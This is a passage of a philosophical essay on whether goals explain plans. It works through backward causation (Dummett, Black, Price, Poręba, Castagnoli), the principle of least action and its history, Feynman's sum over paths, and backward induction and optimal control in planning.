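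The present-state view gives priority to the start: the woman's desire for milk is one of the facts about her at seven o'clock, and the walk is derived from those facts. The defender replies that this is only one way to divide up the facts. A physicist can use the launch speed to work out when the ball will be back, or use the time of its return to work out the launch speed. Similarly, someone who knows the woman's state at seven can work out where she is heading, and someone who knows where she is now and where she is heading can work out what she will do first. On this view, the start and the goal determine the walk together, as the length and width of a field determine its area, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two produces it.

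## Whether a later event could cause an earlier plan

If milk in the kitchen at half past seven helped to produce the woman's plan at seven, that would be backward causation. David Hume's definition of a cause as an object followed by its effect rules this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), philosophers gave the idea little thought until 1954, when Michael Dummett and Antony Flew debated it. Flew argued that it was a contradiction in terms, and Dummett defended the idea.

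In backward causation, a later event would help to make the past what it was, but would not change it. Similarly, someone who puts milk in the fridge tonight helps to make tomorrow a day with fresh milk, but doesn't change it from a day with sour milk. Backward causation requires future events to be as real as past ones, which some philosophers deny.

### Dummett's sleeper and his dancing chief

In his 1954 paper, Dummett imagined a man who regularly wakes three minutes before his alarm clock rings, though he often doesn't know whether anyone has set it. If the clock is set but a fault stops it from ringing, he sleeps late. One morning he wakes early although nobody has wound the clock, and three minutes later a visitor who knows nothing about this pattern happens to set it off. Dummett thought that if this happened, people might reasonably explain the waking by the later ringing.

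Dummett's better-known example comes from *Bringing About the Past* (1964). A tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and travel home for two days. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although by the last two they have already been brave or cowardly.

One argument against dancing on the fifth day is that the chief doesn't need to dance if the men were brave, and dancing won't help if they weren't. Dummett replied that by the same reasoning people shouldn't take shelter in an air raid, because either a bomb is going to kill them or it isn't.

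A second challenge is harder to answer. Suppose observers hurry back and tell the chief that the men were cowards, and someone then asks him to dance anyway. If he dances, that dance did not make the men brave, and enough such cases would destroy the correlation between dancing and bravery. If he finds every time that he can't move his legs, it isn't up to him whether he dances.

Dummett concluded that the chief cannot hold three beliefs together: that his dancing makes it more likely that the men were brave, that he can dance whenever he chooses, and that he can find out how they behaved independently of what he intends to do. But the chief could give up the third belief and reasonably go on dancing. In *Dummett on Reasons to Act and Bringing About the Past* (2022), Garrett and Joven Joaquin accept Dummett's answer to the first challenge but not his answer to the second.

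### Black's test

In 1956 the philosopher Max Black argued that backward causation is impossible. In his example, Houdini announces how a coin will land a minute before someone tosses it, and is always right. Nothing earlier explains his announcements, and they don't influence the coin, so the toss might seem to have caused them.

In *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, Garrett (2022) finds two arguments in Black's reply. The first is that anyone can prevent the toss after Houdini has spoken. The announcement has then happened without its supposed cause, and Black thought it made little sense to say that tosses cause some announcements but not others exactly like them. The second is that someone could learn to control the coin and make it land the opposite way to Houdini's announcement. If she succeeds, Houdini is not always right. If something always stops her, the announcement must be influencing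 the toss, which would be strange, but the cause would still come before its effect. Philosophers call this the bilking argument, using Flew's term.

Garrett answers that events of the same kind can have different causes. A light may be on because of one switch today and a back-up switch tomorrow. Similarly, the toss might cause the announcement on most days, and preventing the toss might cause it on others. He admits that this would be extraordinary, since the tosser's forgetfulness, her death or a bolt of lightning would each have to cause the announcement if it prevented the toss. But he only wants to show that backward causation is possible, and he agrees with Hume that nobody can rule out a causal connection without observation.

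Dummett's conclusion about the chief suggests another reply. Suppose Houdini's answer is inside an envelope, and nobody, including Houdini, can learn it until after the toss. Then nobody can wait for "heads" and arrange for tails. Garrett thinks this doesn't help, because a falling tree, or a person who knew nothing about Houdini, could still prevent the toss.

But ignorance matters more than Garrett allows. Someone who has read the answer can make sure that the coin disagrees with it. Whether a tree falls doesn't depend on what is in the envelope, so a defender of backward causation can say that the envelope will turn out to be empty on days when one does. Finding an answer in it on such a day would be evidence against her, but if it is always empty, the tree's fall doesn't count against her view. It is hard, though, to find an event that stays hidden, since most events leave traces that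 somebody could read.

Dummett also imagined intelligent trees that can observe their world but cannot interfere with it. Apples there roll along the ground, gather speed and leap onto branches, and the trees could explain an apple's movements only by what happened to it afterwards. In Michael Tooley's version, an indestructible wall separates the observers from a golf course where balls fly back to the clubs. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that a wall can't change the nature of what happens behind it. If the observers could break through, they could block the supposed causes, so he concludes that causation on the golf course is ordinary whether or not anyone breaks through.

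Roache (2009), in *Bilking the bilking argument*, answers by imagining people on both sides of a wall, each group seeing the other's world in reverse. When a hole opens, a sceptic from each side climbs through to block a supposed later cause. Neither group has a better claim to be living forwards, so there is no reason why only one sceptic should succeed. They can't both succeed, because each would prove that the other's causation was the backward kind and therefore unreal. Roache concludes that both fail, and that causation in their world runs in both directions. This is a good reason to think backward causation is coherent, but it concerns a whole region that runs in reverse, whereas the woman, the street and the shop all run the same way.

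### Why some physicists take it seriously

Quantum theory may provide events that nobody can read in time. Suppose a source sends out pairs of photons, one to the left and one to the right. At each end an experimenter sets a filter to 0°, 60° or 120°, and the photon either passes or is stopped. Quantum theory allows the source to prepare the photons in an entangled state, in which the two results always agree if the angles are the same but agree only a quarter of the time if the angles are different.

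If each pair left the source with matching instructions, such as "pass at 0°, pass at 60°, stop at 120°", at least two of the three answers would have to be the same, because there are only two possible answers. In this example, the answers for 0° and 60° agree, and the other two pairs of angles disagree. Whatever the instructions are, the results should therefore agree at least a third of the time when the experimenters choose two different angles at random, so such instructions can't explain a rate of only a quarter. John Bell proved the first theorem of this kind in 1964, and experiments have since agreed with quantum theory.

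Many people conclude that what happens at one end somehow affects the other, however far away it is. But the argument assumes that the instructions don't depend on which angles the experimenters will choose later. Huw Price rejects this assumption in *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996). If the later settings affect the photons' earlier state, the instructions can suit the two angles the photons will meet, and agreement a quarter of the time is no longer a problem. The influence runs back along each photon's path to the source, so nothing has to pass directly between the filters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Price as saying that the correlations seem non-local "only if we overlook the present relevance of future interactions".

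Price also thought that quantum theory meets Dummett's condition. To find out a photon's state before it reaches the filter, an experimenter would have to measure the photon, and that measurement would be one of the later interactions that affect the state. So nobody can observe the supposed effect and then prevent its cause, as Black's test requires.

There are other ways to interpret the experiments. One denies that two entangled photons have separate states before anyone measures them, in which case there are no earlier instructions for the future to affect. In an experiment published in 2000, Yoon-Ho Kim and colleagues detected one photon of each pair eight nanoseconds before its partner. The early photon's behaviour seemed to depend on how they would detect the partner, which seems to favour Price, but the pattern appears only when experimenters sort the early results according to the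 later ones. David Ellerman argued in 2015 that interpreting the result as backward causation wrongly assumes the early photon was already in one definite state.

Philippe Eberhard and Ronald Ross proved in 1989 that, if quantum theory is correct, nobody can use these effects to send a signal faster than light. Their theorem rules out any backward influence that people could use, but not every kind of backward influence.

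### What happens when someone blocks the outcome

Even if backward causation occurs among photons, it does not follow that plans involve it. Unlike a photon's state, a plan is easy to read in time to prevent the event it is aimed at. Suppose the woman writes "milk" on a pad at seven. Her neighbour sees the note, runs ahead and buys the last carton. The word is still on the pad and the woman is still on her way to the shop, though she can no longer buy milk there. The neighbour can do this on as many evenings as she likes without anything mysteriously preventing her.

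Plans to get milk are strongly correlated with milk arriving later because the plans help to bring it home. Suppose the woman makes such a plan on 100 evenings out of 200. Milk arrives by eight on 90 of those evenings and on 5 of the other 100, when a visitor brings some. Now suppose the neighbour tosses a coin at five past seven on another 200 evenings. The neighbour makes sure there is milk in the kitchen by eight if the coin lands heads, and none if it lands tails.

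| | Share of evenings with milk on which there had been a plan | Share of evenings without milk on which there had been a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 90 of 95 (95%) | 10 of 105 (10%) |
| The coin decides whether there is milk | about 50 of 100 (50%) | about 50 of 100 (50%) |

In the first row, the milk is excellent evidence of an earlier plan. In the second, it is no evidence, because the coin toss determines whether there is milk later and is unrelated to the plan. If the neighbour instead used her coin at half past six to determine whether the woman made a plan, by emptying the carton or filling it up, milk would still be much more common after a plan. The correlation remains when we intervene on the plan but disappears when we intervene on the outcome, so the plan causes the outcome and not the other way round.

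The figures are invented, but it is easy to describe evidence that would have suggested a later event caused an earlier plan. Dummett's sleeper slept late when the clock was faulty and woke early when a visitor set it off by accident, so his waking matched the ringing even when something unrelated to him determined whether the clock rang. If plans matched later events in this way, people would be less likely to plan a visit to a shop where a pipe was about to burst, and nothing suggests that they are.

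A defender of backward causation could borrow Garrett's reply and say that the milk causes the plan on ordinary evenings and the neighbour's interference causes it on the others. That is possible, but the interference would have to produce plans exactly as often as the milk does, and so would a burst pipe, a power cut and anything else that can keep milk out of a kitchen. If the plan is equally likely whatever happens afterwards, later events cannot explain it.

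Price makes the same distinction with doughnuts in *The practical arrow*. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain kind of doughnut. A man who sees a woman choose one has some evidence that she grew up there. But it would make no sense for her to choose one in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she spent her childhood. An experimenter who made people crave these doughnuts would find that they had grown up in many different places.

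Price thinks interventions break a factor's links with the past because people deliberate before they act. If so, the direction of causation partly reflects the direction in which agents like us live, and agents who lived in the opposite direction would describe things differently. Even so, Price thinks an experimenter's choice of angle could make a difference to a photon's past, so an ordinary person's intervention could in principle reveal a backward effect, although interventions reveal no such effect on plans.

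### Poręba's choice

Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, accepts that the desired outcome can't cause the action, because an action has its purpose even if it fails. He thinks the future may still matter through the concepts people use when they plan.

Poręba's example is addition. If a man has the concept, he will answer 12 when someone asks him to add 5 and 7. But everything he has said so far is compatible with his giving absurd answers from tomorrow onwards, and if he did, we might doubt that he had ever been adding. Poręba takes this argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule, and infers that whether the man has the concept today depends partly on what he will do later. Since nobody can act for a purpose without concepts, Poręba thinks that either the future has some effect on which concepts people have now, or a concept belongs to a whole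 stretch of a person's life, including part of the future, and is not wholly present at any instant, or perhaps both.

On the first alternative, Poręba suggests that the man would not now have the concept of addition if the probabilities of various later outcomes had been different. The later events themselves are not the causes, since he thinks that objects and events as we know them belong to the past and that the future contains only probabilities. He criticises Dummett for treating future causes as if they were everyday events. As a possible mechanism for the influence of these probabilities, he refers to the physicist John Cramer's interpretation of quantum theory, in which waves travel both forwards and backwards in time.

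The neighbour can also change probabilities. Suppose that on some evenings she rolls a die at five past seven and has the shop locked unless she gets a six. The woman's chance of getting milk falls to one in six, but she knows nothing about the die and makes the same plans as before.

Poręba could reply that the relevant probabilities concern what people will themselves think and do. These certainly go together with the concepts people have now, but that has an ordinary explanation. If a man has learned to add, his brain gives correct answers today and will probably give them tomorrow. To find an influence from tomorrow, someone would have to change tomorrow's probabilities without changing his brain today. She might toss a coin at midnight to decide whether to teach him a wrong method. Nobody would expect the answers he gave the afternoon before the toss to depend on the coin.

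The second alternative passes this test because it is not a claim about what produces behaviour. In a football match that ends 1–0, a goal in the tenth minute is the winning goal partly because nobody scores in the remaining eighty. Those eighty minutes help make it true that the goal was the winner, but they don't affect the ball in the tenth minute. Likewise, a man's later answers might help settle whether he was adding, without having affected what he said earlier. Poręba acknowledges that this account does not depend on backward causation, and that whether the future also has any causal influence is a much harder question.

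Defenders of the present-state view could accept it without much trouble. They already have to admit that what a plan is about depends on the agent's past, and they would be admitting that it depends a little on the agent's future too. But they may not have to choose, because they can say that the man was able to add yesterday and lost the ability overnight, as a rope can be strong one day and frayed the next. Poręba thinks no present ability can settle which concept someone has, but he relies for this on Wittgenstein's argument, which he says he is not trying to defend.

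### Algorithms that seem to know the answer

In *Quantum mechanics provides the physical basis of teleological evolutions*, Castagnoli (2026) makes the bolder claim that quantum algorithms, procedures for computers that use quantum states, are drawn towards the solutions they will produce.

Castagnoli's main example is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. Bob hides a ball in one of four drawers and Alice has to find it. If she opens them one at a time, she may need to open three. Grover's algorithm always finds the ball with one opening, because a quantum computer opens all four drawers in a combination called a superposition. Castagnoli observes that Alice could also manage with one opening if she knew beforehand that the ball was in one of two particular drawers, since opening one would tell her whether it was in the other. That knowledge is half the information in the answer,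 and he argues that she can only have got it from the answer she is going to read at the end. With a million drawers, half the information would narrow the search to a thousand, and Grover's algorithm does need roughly that many openings.

The match shows only that the algorithm is as fast as a search with advance knowledge would be. The standard account explains the speed without assuming any such knowledge. It gives each drawer a number, called an amplitude, whose square is the probability of getting that drawer as the answer. Suppose the ball is in drawer 2.

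| Step | Drawer 1 | Drawer 2 | Drawer 3 | Drawer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Open the drawers in superposition, which reverses the sign where the ball is | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| Reflect every number about the average, ¼ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the last step, the probability of drawer 2 is 1. The information about the ball entered at the second step, and the ball had been in the drawer since Bob put it there. Castagnoli writes that his argument does not require knowing how the algorithm works, but examining how it works reveals this other source of information.

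He also assumes that the usual quantum description is incomplete. To complete it, he divides the selection of the answer equally between Bob's measurement at the start, which fixes where the ball is, and Alice's at the end. Someone who doesn't already believe in influences from the future has little reason to divide it this way. Castagnoli has published versions of the theory in physics journals since 2001, some with co-authors. He says the approach never became mainstream because of an unspoken rule against backward causation.

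He extends the theory to living things by assuming that the whole universe evolves as a single quantum system and that life requires very precise values of the physical constants. He suggests that mutations useful for flight might then have been more likely in feathered dinosaurs, millions of years before any of them flew. He calls this part hypothetical but considers the part about algorithms watertight.

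None of this applies to the woman's plan. Castagnoli considers only algorithms that are certain to produce their solution, but she may come home without milk. He says that quantum computers can calculate for only a few dozen microseconds before their surroundings disturb them, and she thinks about the shop for much longer. People also don't show the speed that his theory is meant to explain. If she has left her purse in one of four cupboards and can't remember which, she may have to open three.

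## Whether the end point does any work in physics

The variational reading of plans doesn't need backward causation, because neither the start nor the goal has to act on the other. But the comparison with a thrown ball supports this reading only if the end point contributes something to the ball's flight that the start doesn't.

### From whole paths to single moments

The action integral of the 1 kg ball covers the full two seconds until it returns to the thrower's hand, so each part of its flight seems to depend on the rest.

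To see why it doesn't, write down the ball's height every tenth of a second and then change just one of these heights. The change affects only the two short steps on either side of it. Call the height y, the one before it a and the one after it b. If the ball's speed is constant within each step, the part of the action integral that depends on y is

(y − a)²/0.2 + (b − y)²/0.2 − y

This is stationary when y = (a + b)/2 + 0.05, so each height must be 5 centimetres above the average of its two neighbours. The ball is at 0 when it starts, at 0.95 metres after a tenth of a second and at 1.80 metres after two tenths. The average of the first and last of these heights is 0.90 metres, and the middle one is 5 centimetres higher.

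Rearranging the rule gives b = 2y − a − 0.1, which calculates each height from the previous two. The heights 0 and 0.95 give 1.80, then 0.95 and 1.80 give 2.55, and so on, until the height returns to 0 after two seconds. Someone who knew only the first two heights could calculate the whole flight without knowing when the ball would land.

The exact version uses the same idea. Let L be kinetic minus potential energy, which depends on the height y and the velocity v. As before, add a small change εh(t) to the path. The action integral is stationary if

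∫ (∂L/∂y · h + ∂L/∂v · dh/dt) dt = 0

Integrating the second term by parts turns this into

∫ (∂L/∂y − d/dt ∂L/∂v) · h dt = 0

because the leftover terms at the two ends contain h, which is zero there. The equation must hold for every h, including one that is zero everywhere except for a tiny bump around a single moment. So the bracket must be zero at every moment:

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂y

This is the Euler–Lagrange equation. Butterfield (2004), in *Between Laws and Models*, traces it to a paper Euler wrote in 1736, and credits the short derivation to Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who developed it in letters to Euler from 1754. For the ball, L is ½v² − 10y, so the equation becomes dv/dt = −10, which also follows from Newton's laws. Neither the two seconds nor the return to the hand appears in the equation.

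### Catching the ball

An equation of this kind covers every possible throw, and either the launch speed or the landing time can be used to pick out one of them. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Orzel also objects that anyone who can tell from the start where a ray of light will end knows enough to calculate its path without a variational principle.

Butterfield rejects final causes in mechanics for a related reason, which is mathematical rather than a general objection to purposes. The variational principle is equivalent to the Euler–Lagrange equations, which need only positions and velocities at the start. We can therefore say that the starting conditions and the equations together determine or cause the path. He says this interpretation is "surely just as good" as one in terms of final causes. But if the two are equally good, we have no reason yet to reject final causes. Planck also thought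 that neither description had priority.

We can decide between the two explanations by supposing that someone leans out of a window and catches the ball at the top of its flight, one second after the throw. The ball never returns to the thrower's hand, yet its flight up to the catch is exactly the same, starting with the same launch speed of 10 m/s. The path up to that point therefore didn't depend on the return that supposedly helped to determine it.

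A physicist could calculate the same launch speed from an end point other than the catch. A ball that has to be at 5 metres after one second must also leave the hand at 10 m/s. If someone slides a tray under the ball on its way down, at a height of 3.75 metres, the flight ends after a second and a half, and that end point gives the same launch speed. The original calculation stopped at two seconds, but any point on the path can serve as an end point for the part before it.

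If the thrower sends the ball up at 15 m/s, it will be at 10 metres after one second instead of 5. Changing the launch therefore changes the ball's later path, but interfering with that path, with a hand or a tray, has no effect on the launch. The same pattern held for the woman's plan and her milk when the neighbour interfered.

Requiring the ball to be back after three seconds changes its path from the first instant, but the only way to impose that requirement is to throw harder. A juggler launches the ball at 15 m/s because, before the throw, she wants it back in three seconds. Butterfield observes that some people will find it unnatural to fix a future arrival time and vary the present speed to match.

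He also points out that most of the paths in the comparison break the laws of motion. For example, a ball that rose to 4 metres and returned after two seconds would lose only 8 m/s every second, although gravity takes away 10. It would also start with 32 joules of energy and have 40 at the top. A ball thrown on Earth could not follow this path, so the principle does not describe a ball with several possible flights. The woman, by contrast, can go to either the shop or the petrol station.

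### When the two ends leave the path open

A weight on a spring shows that the start and the end are not even equally good at fixing a path. Suppose a 1 kg weight slides without friction on a spring that pulls it back towards the middle with a force of 1 newton for every metre it has moved. If x is its distance from the middle, L is ½v² − ½x², and the Euler–Lagrange equation is dv/dt = −x. A weight that leaves the middle at a speed of A metres per second then follows

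x = A sin t

The weight is back in the middle after π seconds, or about 3.14, whatever A is. A faster weight has further to go, and its greater speed exactly cancels the greater distance.

If someone knows only that the weight was in the middle at the start and again π seconds later, it could have gone out 1 metre, or 2, or stayed where it was. The action integral doesn't distinguish between these motions. It is ½A² times the integral of cos² t − sin² t, where A is the weight's greatest distance from the middle, and this is zero over the interval for every A. The launch speed would determine which motion occurred. No motion that satisfies the law starts in the middle and is half a metre away π seconds later.

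Length and width play the same role in determining the field's area, but the spring lacks this symmetry. According to Veldman's *Mathematizing Metaphysics* (2023), Patrick d'Arcy raised a related objection in the 1750s, that Maupertuis's principle does not always determine a single path.

For most times other than π seconds, the two ends do fix the motion, so a defender could fairly call π seconds a special case. Starting conditions can also fail to fix the motion. Butterfield mentions a 1992 proof that five particles attracting one another by gravity could all fly off to infinity in a finite time, after which the equations have no solution. But this requires a very contrived arrangement of particles, whereas specifying the two ends can fail for something as simple as a spring.

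The spring also shows that the action integral need not be a minimum. Suppose the weight is in the middle at the start and again after 3π/2 (about 4.71) seconds. The law then allows the weight only to stay still the whole time.

| Path | Action integral |
|---|---|
| Stays in the middle (the actual motion) | 0 |
| Goes out 1 m and back once: x = sin(2t/3) | −0.65 |
| Goes out 1 m on each side in turn: x = sin(4t/3) | +0.92 |

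The integral is lower along one of the two alternative paths than along the actual path, and higher along the other. It is still stationary at the actual path, because a deviation a tenth as large changes it by only a hundredth as much. The actual path is like the top of a mountain pass, which is the highest point on the road across and the lowest point on the ridge. Hamilton complained in 1833 that the quantity nature was supposed to save "is in fact often lavishly expended".

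### Nature's budget

Veldman argues that the eighteenth-century belief that nature uses as little action as possible failed because nobody could put it into mathematics consistently. Historians have usually attributed its end to philosophers' attacks on final causes or to Voltaire's satires. Maupertuis needed action to be a quantity that nature uses up, and he needed nature always to use as little of it as possible, in every physical process. Veldman finds difficulties with each of these requirements.

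To say that nature economizes on a quantity, we need to know where its zero is and which sign counts as using it up. Euler found that the sign of Maupertuis's quantity made no difference to the mechanics, and that there might be no principled way to fix its zero. It was also unclear which quantity was being economized. Distance is speed multiplied by time, so adding up mass times speed over distance gives the same total as adding up mass times speed squared over time. Leibniz had held that mass times speed squared is conserved. D'Arcy could therefore ask which of the two was nature's real action, and whether nature economized on it or merely kept it constant.

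Light reflected from a concave mirror can take the longest path, which was evidence against the claim that nature uses as little as possible. Veldman doesn't think this evidence was decisive, because a determined defender of the claim could have said that nature prefers a minimum wherever circumstances allow one.

That would have forced Maupertuis to give up his claim that his principle covered everything, which was already hard to defend. A balanced lever doesn't move, so it has no path to add anything up along. In a collision, people want to know the speeds afterwards, not the route. Maupertuis wrote separate versions of his principle for light, collisions and bodies at rest, and each minimised something different.

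Euler tried to prove that the versions for rest and for motion were equivalent. At one step he assumed that if nature means to be sparing with bodies at rest, it must also be sparing with bodies in motion. His result had the wrong sign, so the quantity he wanted to be smallest was largest. He replied that the difference between a maximum and a minimum was "of no consequence in Nature itself". But if that is true, nature does not intend to be sparing, and his proof relied on that intention.

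After 1753, Euler stopped arguing for a teleological reading of the principle of least action, and Lagrange later called the principle a simple result of the laws of mechanics. Veldman reads Euler's silence as a change of mind. That is plausible, but Euler never withdrew the claim in print, and an ugly quarrel over who had discovered the principle would also have given him a reason to drop the subject.

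The variational reading of plans doesn't depend on thrift, so someone could accept all these objections to thrift and still hold that two end points determine a path. Glick distinguishes such an end point from a goal. When we ask why light took a particular route from a lamp to a coin, both the lamp and the coin are given in the question, and the light was not trying to reach the coin. If anything in such an explanation resembled a goal, it would be the stationary value of the integral, which belongs to the whole path and is not a later state.

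### A sum over all paths

Feynman, who helped develop quantum theory, asked in a lecture how light finds the quickest path: "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

His own version of quantum theory gives an answer. To find the chance that a particle will get from A to B, take every path between them, including absurd ones, and draw an arrow for each. All the arrows are equally long, but each points in a direction given by the angle

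S/ħ

where S is the action integral for that path and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Then lay the arrows end to end. The square of the distance from the first tail to the last tip gives the probability of arriving at B, up to an overall scale. Two arrows that point the same way add up to twice the length and four times the probability. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel.

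For the ball, the action integrals of the paths that rise to 5 and 5.1 metres differ by about 0.013 joule-seconds. Dividing this difference by ħ gives the angle between their arrows, which is about 2 × 10³¹ full circles. Around 5.1 metres, a tiny change of path turns the arrow through a full circle, so neighbouring arrows point in every direction and cancel. Around 5 metres, where the action integral is stationary, paths that differ in height by less than about 10⁻¹⁷ metres have arrows that point nearly the same way and add up. These paths contribute almost the whole total, so the ball appears to follow a single path. Paul Dirac had proposed this derivation of least action in 1933.

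The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in *Causation in Science* (2018) that this explanation "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of the principle. On her account, no path needs to be chosen in advance, because the other paths cancel out.

Glick disputes almost every step. The principle of least action follows exactly only if ħ is zero, which it isn't. The two theories' agreement about balls doesn't establish which explains the other, and any correct quantum theory has to agree with least action about balls. A law that follows from a deeper one may still describe something real. He also doubts that the sum over paths supplies an ordinary mechanism. For a system of several particles, each path runs through an abstract space where a single point represents the positions of all the particles, so the paths can't interfere the way ripples on a pond do. Feynman seems to have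 treated the paths as a means of calculating.

These are good objections to the claim that quantum theory has replaced the principle of least action with a causal explanation. But Ben-Menahem's argument is stronger than Glick allows, at least about the end point. A physicist can use the sum over paths to calculate the probability that a particle arrives at B without assuming that it will, and can do the same for C and D. So in the theory from which the principle follows, the end point is one of the possible outcomes whose probabilities are calculated, and it plays no part in bringing itself about.

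Glick himself proposes that least action is a constraint, an idea he takes from the philosopher Marc Lange. The conservation of energy is a familiar example. Every attempt to build a perpetual motion machine fails, and the gears and weights of each machine explain why that one failed. Conservation of energy also rules out every such machine, whatever its design, which explains the failures without naming a cause of any of them. Glick thinks least action may explain the ball's flight in a similar way, by limiting what whole histories can be like.

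By Lange's test, the principle of least action is a constraint if it would still hold under different laws of motion, and a coincidence otherwise. The best evidence in Glick's favour is that the principle survived the change from Newton's laws to Einstein's theory of relativity, which greatly impressed Planck. Glick does not claim to have settled the question.

If he is right, some explanations in physics cite no earlier cause, which gives some support to the view that teleological explanation is valid without being causal. This supports the variational reading less, because a constraint on a whole history applies to its middle as much as to its end and gives the end no special role in producing the rest.

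### How widely the principle applies

Under Glick's test, it matters how many laws can take a variational form. Euler, in a 1744 work that Gwern quotes, had no doubt that all of them could. Elsewhere, Gwern claims nearly as broadly that people can use variational reasoning "universally", for rivers, orbits, light and even evolution, by treating each system as if it wanted to minimise or maximise something.

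*Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles*, a 2025 reply, objects that many ordinary systems don't fit variational principles. Physicists cannot derive friction from the usual action integral, so they add it to the Euler–Lagrange equation as a separate term. They also cannot derive the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for the flow of a fluid with internal friction, from an action integral.

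The reply also gives a test, which a landscape can illustrate. Suppose a surveyor records how steeply the ground rises to the east and to the north at every point. In a real landscape, the rises and falls around any closed loop add up to zero, so no landscape has slopes that would let a walker climb all the way round a loop and end where she started. An action integral is like a landscape in which each point is a whole path, and the equation of motion describes its slopes. Some equations, including those with ordinary friction, describe slopes that no such landscape could have.

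The passage the reply criticises starts with the example of a river, which supposedly finds the path that minimises its energy. But the Okavango, in southern Africa, runs into a swamp more than 900 metres above sea level and never reaches the sea. Water follows the slope where it is, so it can get stuck like the stone in the bucket.

River networks may settle into the shape that loses the least energy to friction while draining the land, according to a theory described in Quanta Magazine (2026). In computer simulations, the networks that lost the least energy also matched a pattern known from real rivers, in which a basin twice as large has a main stream about one and a half times as long. But the theory assumes that rivers rearrange themselves to reduce the total loss, and it does not yet explain how they do this. Knowing that the total is at a minimum is not enough to work out how the water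 and mud brought it there.

However, the reply's test applies to an equation as written, and rewriting can change the result. Suppose air resistance slows the ball in proportion to its speed, so that dv/dt = −10 − cv. This equation fails the test. Multiply it by e^(ct), a factor that grows with time, and it passes. The action integral is then

∫ e^(ct) (½v² − 10y) dt

Where no such factor exists, a second variable will do the job. Call it z(t) and take

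∫ z (dv/dt + 10 + cv) dt

This is stationary for every small change to z only if the bracket is zero at every moment, which gives the equation with air resistance again. Similarly, in 1931 the mathematician Harry Bateman paired a spring that has friction with a second, imaginary spring that gains the energy the first one loses.

The trick also works for fluids, and for almost anything that can be written as an equation. Suppose we made up a law that balls rise at exactly one metre per second for ever. The integral of z(v − 1), where v is the upward speed and z is an auxiliary variable, would be stationary for just those flights. Since even a made-up law can have an action integral, we can't infer anything about purposes or end points from the mere fact that a law has one.

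An action integral without extra variables can still be informative. The ordinary integral for a thrown ball is the same whenever someone throws it, so a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918 implies that the ball's energy is constant. The integral for a ball slowed by air resistance contains a factor that grows with time, and that ball loses energy. This information concerns how the law of motion treats different times, not where the ball ends up.

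Glick therefore needs a narrower claim, that different laws would still have had an action integral of the ordinary kind. If he counted every integral mathematicians can construct, his test would be too easy to pass. Friction isn't a clear counterexample to this narrower claim, because it is the combined effect of vast numbers of molecules, which may well obey least action themselves.

### Where a path ends and what a walk is for

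In physics, the end point of a path is by definition on the path, so a ball can't miss it. If a gust adds 1 m/s of upward speed at the top of the ball's flight, the ball comes down after 2.1 seconds instead of 2. Nothing restores the original timing, and the physicist writes down a different end point.

If someone applied a variational principle to every particle in the woman's body on Monday, from seven o'clock to half past, the end point would have to be where those particles actually were at half past seven, in a kitchen without milk. Her goal would not be among the end points. On Tuesday, when the shop was open, the calculation would end with her in a kitchen with milk, but only because she had succeeded.

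So the variational reading needs a different kind of end point, one that can stay the same even when the path leads somewhere else. The caught ball does not provide one. "Back after two seconds" still describes the throw, although it never comes true, but it is only another way of giving the ball's launch speed, and after the gust it no longer describes the flight. If a closed road sends the woman down another street, however, she is still going for milk, because she still wants the milk she wanted before she left the house.

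## What a planner does when it reasons back from its goal

When a road is closed, the woman has to find another route to the milk from where she is. Many planning methods find a route by starting at the goal and working backwards. Because the goal comes first in the calculation, it can seem to come first among the causes too.

### From D back to A

Suppose a courier has to get from A to D through either B or C. The roads from A to B and from B to D take 2 minutes each, and the roads from A to C and from C to D take 3 minutes each. He plans backward from D, writing beside each place on his map the shortest time from there to D. He writes 0 beside D, 2 beside B and 3 beside C. From A, the way through B takes 2 + 2 = 4 minutes and the way through C takes 3 + 3 = 6, so he writes 4 beside A and heads for B. Mathematicians call this method backward induction.

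The courier works backwards through the places, not through time. He wrote the 0 beside D, then the 4 beside A, and then left. Adding up each route from its start would have given the same 4 and 6. If calculating backwards made D a cause of his first step, D would not be a cause when he calculated forwards, even though he would take the same step.

Working backwards is still useful. If there were ten stages between A and D, with two junctions at each stage and a road from every junction to both junctions at the next stage, there would be 1,024 routes to add up. Working backwards takes about forty additions. It also gives the best move from every junction, so a courier who takes a wrong turning already knows which road to take next.

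Suppose workers have closed the road from B to D. If the courier's map still shows it as open, he heads for B, finds the barrier, goes back to A and arrives by the other route after 10 minutes in all. If he corrects the map before he leaves, the shortest time from A becomes 6 minutes and he heads for C. A map can also show an open road as closed.

| | Road from B to D open | Road from B to D closed |
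|---|---|---|
| Map shows it open | Heads for B, arrives after 4 minutes | Heads for B, arrives after 10 minutes |
| Map shows it closed | Heads for C, arrives after 6 minutes | Heads for C, arrives after 6 minutes |

His first move depends on the map. The road determines how long the trip takes, but a barrier on it affects his first move only if somebody has seen it and marked it on the map.

### A condition at the final moment

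Optimal control is the mathematics of steering something at the lowest cost, and it extends the courier's method to continuous motion. Suppose an engineer wants a cart to get close to a mark 20 metres away within 9 seconds. Speed is expensive, and so is missing the mark. If u is the cart's speed and x is how far it has gone, she wants the smallest value of

∫ ½u² dt + ½(x(9) − 20)²

In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed a method based on a value function, V(x, t), which is the lowest cost still to come for a cart at position x at time t. When time runs out, only the miss counts, so V(x, 9) = ½(x − 20)². At any earlier moment, the lowest cost to come is the cost of the next instant plus the lowest cost from wherever that instant leaves the cart. For very short instants, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

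−∂V/∂t = the minimum over u of [½u² + u ∂V/∂x]

The bracket is smallest when u = −∂V/∂x, and the solution is

V = (20 − x)² / (2(10 − t)), which gives u = (20 − x)/(10 − t)

The cart should therefore set off at 2 metres per second and keep to that speed. It stops 2 metres short, at a total cost of 20. Going the whole way would require a speed of 2.22 metres per second and cost 22.2.

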